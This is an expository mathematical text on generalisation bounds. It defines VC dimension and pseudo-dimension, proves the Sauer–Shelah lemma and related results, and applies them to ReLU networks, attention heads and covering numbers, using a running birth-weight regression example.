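# Pseudo-dimension and generalisation bounds for neural networks and transformers

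## Generalisation, uniform convergence and the VC dimension

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when good results on a finite set of examples carry over to new cases. This depends largely on the richness of the set of functions from which a learning procedure chooses. A richer set can fit more data, but a good fit is then weaker evidence that the results will carry over. The pseudo-dimension is a whole number that measures this richness for functions with numerical outputs, including neural networks. It extends the older VC dimension, which applies to functions with yes-or-no outputs and is named after the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published the proofs of results they had drafted in July 1966 and announced in 1968.

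### A learning problem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of predicting a baby's birth weight from three ultrasound measurements: head circumference, abdominal circumference and thigh bone length. The input x consists of these k = 3 measurements, and the target y is the weight. The sample contains m pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, one for each past birth. The theory assumes that these pairs are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, and that future births come from the same distribution. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, concede that real data often break the independence assumption.

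A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. Squared difference is the usual choice for regression, but absolute difference is easier to interpret, so we use $\ell(f(x), y) = |f(x) - y|$. We measure weight in units of 5 kg and clip weights and predictions to $[0,1]$. Every loss then lies in $[0,1]$, and a loss of 0.05 means an error of 250 grams.

The risk of a function f is its average loss over the whole distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

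$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), y)], \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

We cannot compute $R(f)$ because we don't know the distribution. The difference $R(f) - \hat R(f)$ is the generalisation gap. Empirical risk minimisation fixes a function class $\mathcal F$ (say, all weighted sums of the three measurements plus a constant) and returns the member with the smallest empirical risk. The aim is a small excess risk, which is the difference between the risk of the returned function and that of the best function in the class.

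### Why one function is easy and a chosen function is not

Suppose a doctor writes down a formula for birth weight before looking at any of the m records. Its losses on the records are then independent numbers in [0,1] whose mean is R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray:

$$P\big(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of ε = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which holds when m is at least 738.

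Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a function chosen using the sample, because the function's losses on the sample are then no longer independent draws with mean R(f). For example, the function that returns the recorded weight for every baby in the sample and 0 for every other baby has zero empirical risk, but its error on a new baby is the baby's entire weight. Empirical risk minimisation creates a milder form of the same problem, since it favours functions whose empirical risk happens to be below R(f).

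The remedy is to bound the gap for every function in the class at once. If $\mathcal F$ has N members, the union bound applies: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the N gaps exceeds ε is thus at most $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, and this falls below a chosen failure probability δ when

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

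For 1,000 functions with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the 738 examples that sufficed for one function give a sum of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, which is useless as a bound on a probability. With 2,120 examples, the sum drops to 0.05. Choosing from a thousand times as many functions therefore requires less than three times the data. Going from a thousand functions to a million requires only about 1,380 more examples, because the number needed grows logarithmically with N.

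A bound of this kind, with one sample size that works for all members of the class and for every distribution, is what uniform convergence means. It leads directly to a guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. Let $\hat f$ be the function with the smallest empirical risk and $f^*$ the one with the smallest risk. If every gap in the class is at most ε in size, then

$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le \hat R(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

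The middle step holds because $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk. So with 2,120 births, the chosen formula has an average error within 500 grams of the best of the thousand. To get within 250 grams, the gaps have to shrink to 0.025, which takes 8,478 births, since halving the error quadruples the number of births needed.

The guarantee on the gap holds for any function in $\mathcal F$, however the procedure arrives at it. The function may be an exact minimiser, the result of an unfinished training run or a guess. The bound therefore has to cover the worst function in the class, even if training would never reach it. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the main insight of Vapnik and Chervonenkis is that the worst case over all functions the procedure could choose determines whether empirical risk minimisation succeeds in the limit.

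One sample size can serve every distribution, including those with rare cases that no sample is likely to contain, because such cases contribute little to the risk. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with a person who never buys coffee below one euro. This person has no data on cheap coffee and would rate it inaccurately but, for the same reason, will seldom have to rate it.

### Infinite classes: counting patterns

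The weighted sums of three measurements form an infinite class, so N = ∞ and the union bound gives no useful guarantee. We can instead count only the functions that a computer can store. Three weights and a constant in 64-bit numbers allow at most $2^{256}$ functions, and the finite-class formula then requires 36,227 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this method for rough estimates, but note the drawback that the answer depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic the same class needs 18,483 examples, although its predictions hardly change.

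Vapnik and Chervonenkis found it better to count the patterns of outputs that a class produces on a sample than to count its functions. Their theory is about functions with yes/no outputs. In a cruder version of the birth-weight task, for example, each function flags a baby if a single measurement x lies between two numbers a and b. There are infinitely many such intervals, but any two that contain the same sample points give the same outputs on the sample, so m points allow only finitely many patterns. The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of yes/no patterns that the class produces on any m points.

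An interval contains either a consecutive run of m distinct points on the line or none of them. There are m(m+1)/2 non-empty runs, so τ(m) = m(m+1)/2 + 1. On three points, intervals can produce 7 of the 8 possible patterns, all except yes, no, yes. They can produce 56 of the 1,024 patterns on ten points, and 5,051 of roughly $10^{30}$ on a hundred.

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible pattern of yes/no labels on them, and its VC dimension v is the size of the largest set it shatters. To prove that a class has VC dimension v, one must show that it shatters some set of v points but no set of v + 1 points. Intervals shatter any two distinct points but never three, so v = 2. Yes/no rules that cut k-dimensional space with a flat boundary have v = k + 1, which equals their number of parameters. In general, the two numbers can differ. The rule "yes if sin(wx) ≥ 0" has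 the single parameter w but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern on suitably placed points.

A class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned. If a class shatters 2m points, the labels of m of them give no information about the other m, because every possible labelling of the rest is fitted by some function in the class that also fits the first m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning procedure there is then a distribution on which some function in the class makes no errors, but the procedure, given m examples, has probability at least 1/7 of returning a function that errs on at least an eighth of cases.

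### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

With a finite VC dimension, the growth function equals $2^m$ up to m = v. The Sauer–Shelah lemma describes what happens beyond that point:

$$\tau(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{v} \binom{m}{i} \le \left(\frac{em}{v}\right)^{v},$$

where the last form holds for m > v + 1. Growth switches from exponential to polynomial, with nothing in between. For v = 10 and m = 1,000 the bound is about $10^{24}$ patterns, against $10^{301}$ conceivable ones. For intervals the sum in the middle is exactly m(m+1)/2 + 1, so the lemma cannot be improved in general. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, had the same dichotomy with an exponent one larger.

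We prove the stronger claim that, on any m points, the number of patterns a class produces is at most the number of subsets of those points it shatters, including the empty set. We use induction on m and set one point c aside.

- Each pattern on the other m − 1 points extends to c with one answer or with both. The total number of patterns is therefore the number of patterns on the other points plus the number of those that extend with both answers.
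- By induction, the patterns on the other points are no more numerous than the shattered subsets that omit c.
- Now apply the induction to the patterns that extend with both answers. Whenever they shatter a subset B, the class also shatters B together with c, because both answers at c are available. These patterns are therefore no more numerous than the shattered subsets that contain c.

Adding the two counts proves the claim. A class of VC dimension v shatters no subset with more than v points, and the sum in the lemma is the number of subsets of size v or less.

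Polynomial growth matters because it rescues the union bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis draw a second, imaginary sample of m points. If some function's error rate on the real sample is far from its risk, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples are also far apart. That comparison involves only 2m points, on which the class has at most τ(2m) patterns, however many functions it contains. For each pattern, a random reshuffling of the points between the samples rarely produces a large difference. The result, for m ≥ 2/ε², is

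$$P\Big(\sup_{f \in \mathcal F} |\hat R(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 4\,\tau(2m)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/8}.$$

If τ(2m) were $2^{2m}$, it would grow faster than the exponential factor decays, and the bound would be vacuous for every m. When τ is polynomial, the exponential decay eventually dominates. Since the logarithm of τ(m) is about v log m, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the VC dimension as the logarithm of an "intrinsic" cardinality of the class.

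"Eventually" can be late. For intervals, with ε = δ = 0.05 as before, the 1971 inequality needs about 89,200 examples. A later version in Petersen and Zech's book limits the amount by which any risk exceeds its empirical risk to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(em/v)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which brings the figure down to about 23,500. That is still a lot of data for choosing two endpoints. The constants in such bounds are pessimistic, and the dependence on v is the part to take seriously. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give upper and lower bounds on the sample size for uniform convergence that are both proportional to $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, so for yes/no functions the VC dimension settles the matter up to a constant factor.

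### Networks and attention heads

A feedforward network computes a function of k input numbers in L successive layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. With weight matrices $A_\ell$ and bias vectors $b_\ell$,

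$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = \max(0,\, A_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) \;\text{ for } \ell < L, \qquad f(x) = A_L h_{L-1} + b_L .$$

The last layer has no ReLU, so the output can be any real number. A network that predicts birth weight from three inputs, with two intermediate layers of four units each, has depth L = 3, U = 8 non-linear units and W = 16 + 20 + 5 = 41 trainable parameters. Its function class is the set of all functions the network can compute as those 41 parameters vary.

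A transformer works on a sequence of T vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, for instance one per word of a text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it from feedforward blocks, which process every position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies each vector by three trainable matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

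$$Q_i = M_Q x_i, \qquad K_i = M_K x_i, \qquad V_i = M_V x_i .$$

The inner product of query i with key j, divided by √r, is the score of position j for position i; here r is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle Q_i, K_j\rangle/\sqrt r)}{\sum_{l=1}^{T}\exp(\langle Q_i, K_l\rangle/\sqrt r)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij} V_j .$$

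Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the largest weight to 0.99995. As the multiplier grows, all the weight moves to the highest score, and this limit is called hard attention. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study it in place of softmax in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. The factor √r keeps scores moderate, because the raw inner product has variance r when the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In language models the sums usually run only over positions j ≤ i, so that no position uses later ones.

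Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel on vectors of length 512, with queries, keys and values of length 64, so each head has 98,304 weights. Yang and colleagues also add bias vectors to the three projections. Every position uses the same matrices, so W does not depend on the sequence length.

### From yes or no to numbers

The VC dimension is defined for yes/no answers, but all these networks output numbers. Asking whether the predicted weight is below a threshold, such as 2.5 kg, turns the birth-weight network into a yes/no rule with a VC dimension. But a single threshold can miss nearly all the differences between functions. If a class's predictions all lie between 3 and 4 kg, each of its functions answers "no" for every baby, so the VC dimension is 0. Yet the class may still be able to reproduce any list of recorded weights in that range, as the memorising function did. The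 pseudo-dimension avoids this problem by giving each point its own threshold.

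## The definition of pseudo-dimension and classes where it can be computed

### Points and thresholds

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions with real outputs. It pseudo-shatters the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if there are thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_n$ such that, for each of the $2^n$ patterns $b$ of zeros and ones, some function $f_b$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$f_b(x_i) > t_i \;\text{ if } b_i = 1, \qquad f_b(x_i) \le t_i \;\text{ if } b_i = 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

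The pseudo-dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The thresholds can differ from point to point, but the same thresholds must work for all $2^n$ patterns.

For an example with two points, suppose we predict birth weight from head circumference x alone, using straight lines f(x) = ax + c. Take two babies with heads of 32 and 36 cm, and set the thresholds at 3.2 kg for the first and 3.6 kg for the second. Four lines produce the four patterns:

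| Line | Prediction at 32 cm (threshold 3.2) | Prediction at 36 cm (threshold 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 3.8 | 3.8, above | 3.8, above |
| f(x) = 3.4 | 3.4, above | 3.4, below |
| f(x) = 3.1 + 0.15(x − 32) | 3.1, below | 3.7, above |
| f(x) = 3.1 | 3.1, below | 3.1, below |

With a common threshold of 2.5 kg, the four lines would look identical.

If we add a third baby with a head of 34 cm, a line's prediction for this baby is the average of its predictions for the other two. The other two babies' thresholds average 3.4. If the third threshold is 3.4 or more, no line can exceed it while staying at or below the outer two. If it is less than 3.4, no line can stay at or below it while exceeding the outer two. Either way, lines cannot produce every pattern. The same argument, with a weighted average, works for any three points and any thresholds, so straight lines have pseudo-dimension 2.

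Constant functions have pseudo-dimension 1. A constant can be above or below a threshold at one point, but with two points, any constant above the larger threshold is also above the smaller one. In the table, only the pattern "below, above" needed a sloped line.

The pseudo-dimension is the same whether an output equal to its threshold counts as above or below. Shattering $n$ points takes only $2^n$ functions, so at each point there is a gap between the lowest output counted as above the threshold and the highest counted as below, and we can move the threshold into that gap. Requiring outputs to clear their thresholds by at least γ gives the fat-shattering dimension, which never exceeds the pseudo-dimension (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022, *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*).

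Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, credit the pseudo-dimension to the statistician David Pollard's work from 1984 and 1990. Haussler (1992), in *Decision theoretic generalizations of the PAC model*, adapted Pollard's methods to machine learning. The PAC ("probably approximately correct") model is a framework for learning yes/no functions that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Haussler extended this framework to allow any sets of inputs, outcomes and actions, any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and a numerical loss that depends on the action and the outcome. Regression is then a special case in which the action is a predicted number. Because the functions in such problems have real values, Haussler replaced the VC dimension with the pseudo-dimension.

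### The regions under the graphs

We can turn a real-valued function f into a yes/no function that indicates whether a point (x, y) lies under the graph of f, meaning y < f(x). The regions under the graphs of all functions in $\mathcal F$ form the subgraph class of $\mathcal F$, and the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal F$ equals the VC dimension of this class.

If $\mathcal F$ pseudo-shatters $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_n$, then the subgraph class shatters the n pairs $(x_i, t_i)$, because a pair lies under the graph of $f$ exactly when $f(x_i) > t_i$. Conversely, suppose the subgraph class shatters n pairs. Their x values must be distinct, because if two pairs had the same x, any subgraph containing the higher one would also contain the lower. So $\mathcal F$ pseudo-shatters the n values of x, with the y-coordinates as thresholds.

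Results about the VC dimension thus carry over to real-valued classes once we replace points by point–threshold pairs. For instance, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that a class of pseudo-dimension d produces at most $(en/d)^d$ above/below patterns on n > d + 1 points with fixed thresholds. Statisticians call classes of finite pseudo-dimension VC-subgraph classes.

We can also treat the thresholds as values of a single function g, with $t_i = g(x_i)$. The pseudo-dimension is then the largest VC dimension we can get by subtracting some fixed g from every member of the class and taking signs. Taking g = 0 shows that the pseudo-dimension is at least the VC dimension of the signs. It also follows that adding the same function to every member of a class leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged. If a hospital corrects an old formula h for birth weight by adding a straight line in head circumference,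 the corrected formulas h(x) + ax + c have pseudo-dimension 2, however complicated h is. The VC dimension of their signs is also 2, the same as for straight lines, even if h is so wavy that they change sign many times.

### Vector spaces of functions

A class of functions is a vector space if it contains every sum and every multiple of its members. Its dimension D is the number of functions in a basis, which is a set $f_1, \dots, f_D$ such that every member of the class is a weighted sum of them and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Anthony and Bartlett show that the pseudo-dimension of such a class equals D. They credit Richard Dudley with the linear-algebra argument, which he gave in 1978 for yes/no functions, and Pollard with extending it.

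To show that the pseudo-dimension is at least D, we look for D points at which the class can take any values whatever. Assign to each point x the vector $(f_1(x), \dots, f_D(x))$. If all these vectors lay in a space of fewer than D dimensions, there would be coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_D$, not all zero, with $c_1 f_1(x) + \dots + c_D f_D(x) = 0$ for every x, and the functions would not form a basis. So some D points have linearly independent vectors. At these points the D equations

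$$w_1 f_1(x_i) + \dots + w_D f_D(x_i) = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, D,$$

have a solution for any targets $y_i$, and the class can produce every pattern around any thresholds we like.

To show that the pseudo-dimension is at most D, take any D + 1 points with any thresholds. The vectors of outputs $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_{D+1}))$ form a space of at most D dimensions inside a space of D + 1. There are therefore coefficients $c_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i c_i f(x_i) = 0$ for every f in the class. Subtracting the thresholds gives

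$$\sum_{i=1}^{D+1} c_i\,\big(f(x_i) - t_i\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{D+1} c_i t_i .$$

The right-hand side is the same for every f. By reversing the signs of all the $c_i$ if necessary, we can assume that it is either negative, or zero with at least one $c_i$ positive. Suppose a function in the class has the pattern "above" at the points with $c_i > 0$ and "not above" at the others. Then no term on the left is negative, and the terms with $c_i > 0$ are positive. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero, which contradicts the equation if the right-hand side is negative. If the right-hand side is zero, some $c_i$ is positive, so the left-hand side is greater than zero, which is also a contradiction. So no function in the class has this pattern, and the class does not pseudo-shatter the points.

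For straight lines at 32, 34 and 36 cm, the coefficients are 1, −2 and 1, which gives the averaging argument used earlier. Geometrically, the outputs of a D-dimensional class at D + 1 points lie in a flat set of at most D dimensions. The thresholds divide the space into $2^{D+1}$ regions, and no such flat set meets all of them. For constant functions at two points, the set is the diagonal line of pairs (c, c). Two thresholds divide the plane into four quadrants, and a straight line can pass through at most three of them.

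Affine functions of k inputs, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_k x_k + w_0$, form a vector space with the k coordinates and the constant 1 as a basis. To check that these are independent, suppose a linear combination of them is zero everywhere. Setting x = 0 leaves only the constant's coefficient, so it is zero. Setting one coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0 then shows that that coordinate's coefficient is also zero. The pseudo-dimension is therefore k + 1, which is 4 for the birth-weight formula with three measurements. The check uses only inputs of 0 and 1, so the pseudo-dimension is still k + 1 when every input is binary.

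Adding products and powers of the inputs enlarges the basis. Anthony and Bartlett show, by counting the distinct monomials, that polynomials of degree at most q in k inputs have pseudo-dimension $\binom{k+q}{q}$. Quadratics in the three measurements have ten monomials: the constant, three linear terms, three squares and three products. Quadratics in 100 inputs have 5,151. If the inputs are binary, the squares add nothing, because $x^2 = x$ when x is 0 or 1, so the pseudo-dimension for three inputs falls from ten to seven.

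A subset of a D-dimensional vector space of functions has pseudo-dimension at most D, because it cannot shatter more points than the whole space. This bound applies to a network whose earlier layers are fixed. If we train only the last layer of the 41-parameter birth-weight network, the outputs are weighted sums of four fixed functions plus a constant, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 5.

The 41-parameter network also shows how misleading a parameter count can be. If we remove its ReLUs, each layer is affine, and so is the whole network. It can then compute exactly the affine functions of its three inputs, so its pseudo-dimension is 4. Anthony and Bartlett observe that, for networks of linear units in general, the pseudo-dimension does not grow with the number of parameters.

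### Non-decreasing transformations of the output

When predictions are clipped to [0,1], as in the birth-weight problem, the functions no longer form a vector space, since the sum of two clipped functions may exceed 1. But clipping applies a non-decreasing function to the output, and composing every function in a class with the same non-decreasing function σ cannot raise the pseudo-dimension. Anthony and Bartlett attribute this result to Haussler.

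For the proof, suppose the transformed functions $\sigma(f_b)$ produce all $2^n$ patterns at n points $x_i$ with thresholds $t_i$. At each point $x_i$, the original functions $f_b$ split into an "above" group, whose transformed outputs exceed $t_i$, and a "below" group, whose transformed outputs do not. Because σ is non-decreasing, every original output in the "above" group is larger than every one in the "below" group. Both groups are finite, so we can choose a new threshold between the lowest original output in the "above" group and the highest in the "below" group. With these new thresholds, the original functions produce the same patterns as the transformed ones, so the original class pseudo-shatters the same points.

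Applying σ can lower the pseudo-dimension, since a constant σ turns every member of the class into the same function and leaves only one pattern. If σ is continuous and strictly increasing, applying the theorem to σ and then to its inverse shows that the pseudo-dimension stays the same. The standard sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ meets these conditions, so putting one on the output of a network doesn't change its pseudo-dimension. Taking σ to be a step function, which maps positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0, gives another proof that the VC dimension of the signs is at most the pseudo-dimension.

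Affine functions clipped to [0,1] still have pseudo-dimension k + 1. The theorem gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, we use the k + 1 points at which affine functions can take any combination of values, and set every threshold to 0.5. Clipping never moves an output across 0.5, so the clipped functions can still produce every pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds.

### One parameter and infinite dimension

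The theorem fails if σ is not monotone. For example, the functions f(x) = ax form a vector space of dimension 1, but applying the sine to them gives the family sin(ax) from the previous section. This family has infinite pseudo-dimension because its signs have infinite VC dimension.

Anthony and Bartlett's proof uses the points 1, 2, 4, …, $2^{n-1}$, with every threshold at zero. Given a pattern of n binary digits $b_1, \dots, b_n$, set

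$$a = 2\pi\left(\frac{b_1}{2} + \frac{b_2}{4} + \dots + \frac{b_n}{2^n} + \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\right).$$

The number in brackets, written in binary, is $0.b_1 b_2 \dots b_n 1$. Multiplying it by the i-th point, $2^{i-1}$, shifts the digits i − 1 places to the left. The sine has period 2π, so only the digits after the binary point affect its value, and the first of these is $b_i$. If $b_i = 0$, the fractional part lies strictly between 0 and ½, and the sine is positive. If $b_i = 1$, the fractional part lies strictly between ½ and 1, and the sine is negative. Every sign pattern on these n points is therefore achievable, for any n.

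For the pattern "above, below, above" at 1, 2 and 4, the digits are 0, 1, 0. The bracket is 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, so a = 5π/8. The three values of sin(ax) are 0.92, −0.71 and 1.

The parameter a stores the labels in its binary digits, one digit per label. A class must contain at least $2^n$ functions to shatter n points, so if we store a in 64 bits, the family can shatter at most 64 points. If a is a real number with unlimited precision, there is no limit on the number of points the family can shatter.

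One might hope that the sine is a special case and that networks with well-behaved units are safe. Anthony and Bartlett rule this out with the activation function

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} + c\,z^3 e^{-z^2} \sin z .$$

For a small enough positive c, this function is smooth, approaches 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and bends the same way as the standard sigmoid on each side of zero. With c = 0.05 the two graphs are hard to tell apart by eye. Yet a network with one input, two such units and five parameters has infinite VC dimension. To see why, give the two units the inputs ax and −ax and add their outputs. The ordinary sigmoid parts sum to 1. After we subtract that 1, what remains is

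$$2c\,(ax)^3 e^{-a^2x^2}\sin(ax),$$

which has the same sign as sin(ax) for positive a and x. The network can therefore reproduce every pattern of the sine family. Finite bounds for networks have to use the exact form of the activation function, because smoothness and a sigmoid-like shape do not guarantee them.

### Non-decreasing functions on the line

The sine family already has infinite VC dimension. The class of all non-decreasing functions on the line has infinite pseudo-dimension, but its VC dimension after we take signs is only 1. A non-decreasing function can be positive or not at any single point, but it can't be positive at one point and not at another point to its right. The VC dimension is still 1 if we threshold at any other value instead of zero, as long as the threshold is the same at every point.

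Now take the points 1, 2, …, n and let the threshold at point i be i. For any pattern of "above" and "below", set f(i) = i + ½ where the pattern is "above" and f(i) = i − ½ where it is "below". Then f(i) ≤ i + ½ ≤ f(i + 1), so f never decreases from one point to the next, and we can hold it constant between them. The class therefore pseudo-shatters n points for every n.

Suppose f gives birth weight as a non-decreasing function of head circumference, with outputs in [0,1] and 5 kg as the unit. If we fit the same construction into this range for n babies, neighbouring thresholds are 1/(n + 1) apart, and each output clears its threshold by only 1/(2(n + 1)). This clearance is about 227 grams for ten babies and 2.5 grams for a thousand. The pseudo-dimension does not depend on the size of the clearance, but the fat-shattering dimension does, and it is finite for this class at every margin γ.

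### From VC bounds to pseudo-dimension bounds for networks

For vector spaces, the VC dimension of the signs and the pseudo-dimension are both D, since the lower-bound half of the proof works with all thresholds at zero. Networks are not vector spaces, because the sum of two functions that a network can compute may need a larger network. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless states that the two dimensions are equal for any network with fixed architecture and activation functions. It cites a theorem of Anthony and Bartlett, but that theorem is weaker than this claim, and the equality fails for a very small network.

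Take one input, one ReLU and an output with a bias:

$$f(x) = w\max(0,\, vx + u) + b .$$

Each such function is flat on one side of a kink and linear on the other, so it is monotone. The set where it is positive is therefore a half-line, the whole line or empty. This means no such function can produce the pattern "yes, no, yes" on three points. All four patterns occur on two points because the function can rise or fall, so the VC dimension is 2.

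But the network pseudo-shatters the points 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2:

- The constants 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 exceed three, two, one and none of the thresholds, starting from the left.
- On these points the rising lines 2x − 2.5 and 2x − 3.5 give "below, above, above" and "below, below, above".
- The function 0.5 + 2 max(0, x − 2) has the values 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which gives "above, below, above".
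- The function 1.5 − 2 max(0, 2 − x) has the values −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which gives "below, above, below".

This gives all eight patterns on three points. Shattering four points would require two functions in the class whose difference changes sign three times. Two functions in the class can cross at most twice, because each has one kink and one flat side, so the pseudo-dimension is 3.

For a network with an output bias b, the VC dimension is the same whichever common threshold we use to define it, because lowering b by t has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0 to t. This makes it plausible that the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension, but does not prove it, because one bias cannot reproduce thresholds that differ between points.

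The remedy is to treat the threshold as one more input. Give the network an extra input y and connect it directly to the output with weight −1, so that the enlarged network computes f(x) − y. This is positive at $(x_i, t_i)$ exactly when $f(x_i) > t_i$. With the weight held at −1, its signs are the subgraph class of the original network, and letting the weight vary can only add functions. If we write N for the original network and N⁺ for the enlarged one, we have

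$$\mathrm{VC}(N) \;\le\; \mathrm{Pdim}(N) \;\le\; \mathrm{VC}(N^+).$$

The enlarged network has one more parameter and no additional non-linear units. If an architecture allows connections only between neighbouring layers, two extra ReLUs per layer can carry y to the output, since y = max(0, y) − max(0, −y).

For their theorem, Anthony and Bartlett use a version that works for any network with a single real output. They feed the old output and the new input into an added threshold unit, which adds two parameters and one unit to the network. They show that the extra unit is unnecessary if the output unit applies a non-decreasing function that is continuous from the right, because comparing the output with y is then equivalent to comparing the weighted sum inside the output unit with some other threshold.

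A VC bound for networks with W parameters thus becomes a pseudo-dimension bound when we replace W by W + 1 or W + 2. Anthony and Bartlett's bound for networks of standard sigmoid units, for example, is

$$\mathrm{Pdim} \le \big((W+2)U\big)^2 + 11\,(W+2)\,U\log_2\!\big(18\,(W+2)\,U^2\big),$$

where U includes the output unit. For a network with 41 parameters and nine sigmoid units, writing W + 2 in place of W raises the figure from about 200,600 to about 217,600. The increase is minor next to the looseness of a bound that runs to six digits for 41 parameters.

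The error in the equality claim therefore has little effect on Bartlett and colleagues' conclusions. Their lower bounds on the VC dimension are also lower bounds on the pseudo-dimension. Their upper bounds hold for the enlarged network, and its one extra parameter does not change how fast the bounds grow with size and depth.

Proofs of this kind need little change to handle thresholds. Such a proof typically treats the inputs as fixed numbers and the output at each point as a polynomial in the parameters, or as several polynomials that apply in different regions of parameter space. It then bounds the number of sign patterns these polynomials can produce as the parameters vary. Subtracting $t_i$ changes only the constant term of the polynomials for the $i$-th point. The bound stays the same because the number of polynomials and their degree do not change.

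## From pseudo-dimension to covering numbers and sample sizes

A finite pseudo-dimension limits the number of above/below patterns a class can produce. But regression guarantees concern average losses, and two functions with the same pattern can have different average losses. We therefore look for a finite list of functions that comes close to every member of the class. The union bound gives a guarantee for all the functions on the list at once, and this extends to the rest of the class with a small added error because every member is close to a function on the list. We assume outputs lie in [0, B] until we discuss unbounded outputs.

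### Covering and packing numbers

On a sample of m points, we measure the distance between two functions either on average or at the worst point:

$$\rho_1(f,g) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m |f(x_i)-g(x_i)|, \qquad \rho_\infty(f,g) = \max_{i}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|.$$

An ε-cover is a set of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them, and the covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. An ε-packing is a set of members that are all more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest. For either distance,

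$$M(2\varepsilon) \le N(\varepsilon) \le M(\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality holds because no function can be within ε of two members of a 2ε-packing, so an ε-cover needs a separate function for each member. The second holds because a largest ε-packing is also an ε-cover. If it missed some function, we could add that function to get a larger packing.

For constant functions with values in [0,1] and ε = 0.1, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a smallest cover. At most ten constants can be pairwise more than 0.1 apart, and at most five pairwise more than 0.2 apart, so the three numbers in the inequality are 5, 5 and 10.

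### Random thresholds

To bound the packing number by the pseudo-dimension d, suppose that M functions are all more than ε apart in average distance. Pick a sample point $x_i$ at random and a threshold t uniformly from [0, B]. For any two of the functions, f and g, the threshold falls between $f(x_i)$ and $g(x_i)$ with probability $\rho_1(f,g)/B$, which is more than ε/B. When this happens, one function is above the threshold at $x_i$ and the other is not.

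Now draw n such point–threshold pairs independently. The probability that none of them separates f from g is less than $(1-\varepsilon/B)^n \le e^{-n\varepsilon/B}$. There are fewer than M²/2 pairs of functions, so with n = (2B/ε) ln M draws, the expected number of unseparated pairs is below ½. Some draw must therefore separate them all, which means that the M functions have M different patterns on n point–threshold pairs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns, so

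$$M \le \left(\frac{2eB\ln M}{\varepsilon d}\right)^{d}.$$

M appears on both sides, but only through its logarithm on the right, so solving the inequality gives a bound of order $\big(\tfrac B\varepsilon\log\tfrac B\varepsilon\big)^d$. Haussler's 1992 version of this argument, which he credits to Pollard, gives $2\big(\tfrac{2eB}{\varepsilon}\ln\tfrac{2eB}{\varepsilon}\big)^d$. With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, Haussler's bound is about 5 × 10²³ functions.

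The argument extends to functions with K outputs. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) draws a separate threshold for each output and obtains a bound with (B/ε)^K in place of B/ε. The logarithm of the packing number then grows roughly in proportion to K.

### Haussler's bound

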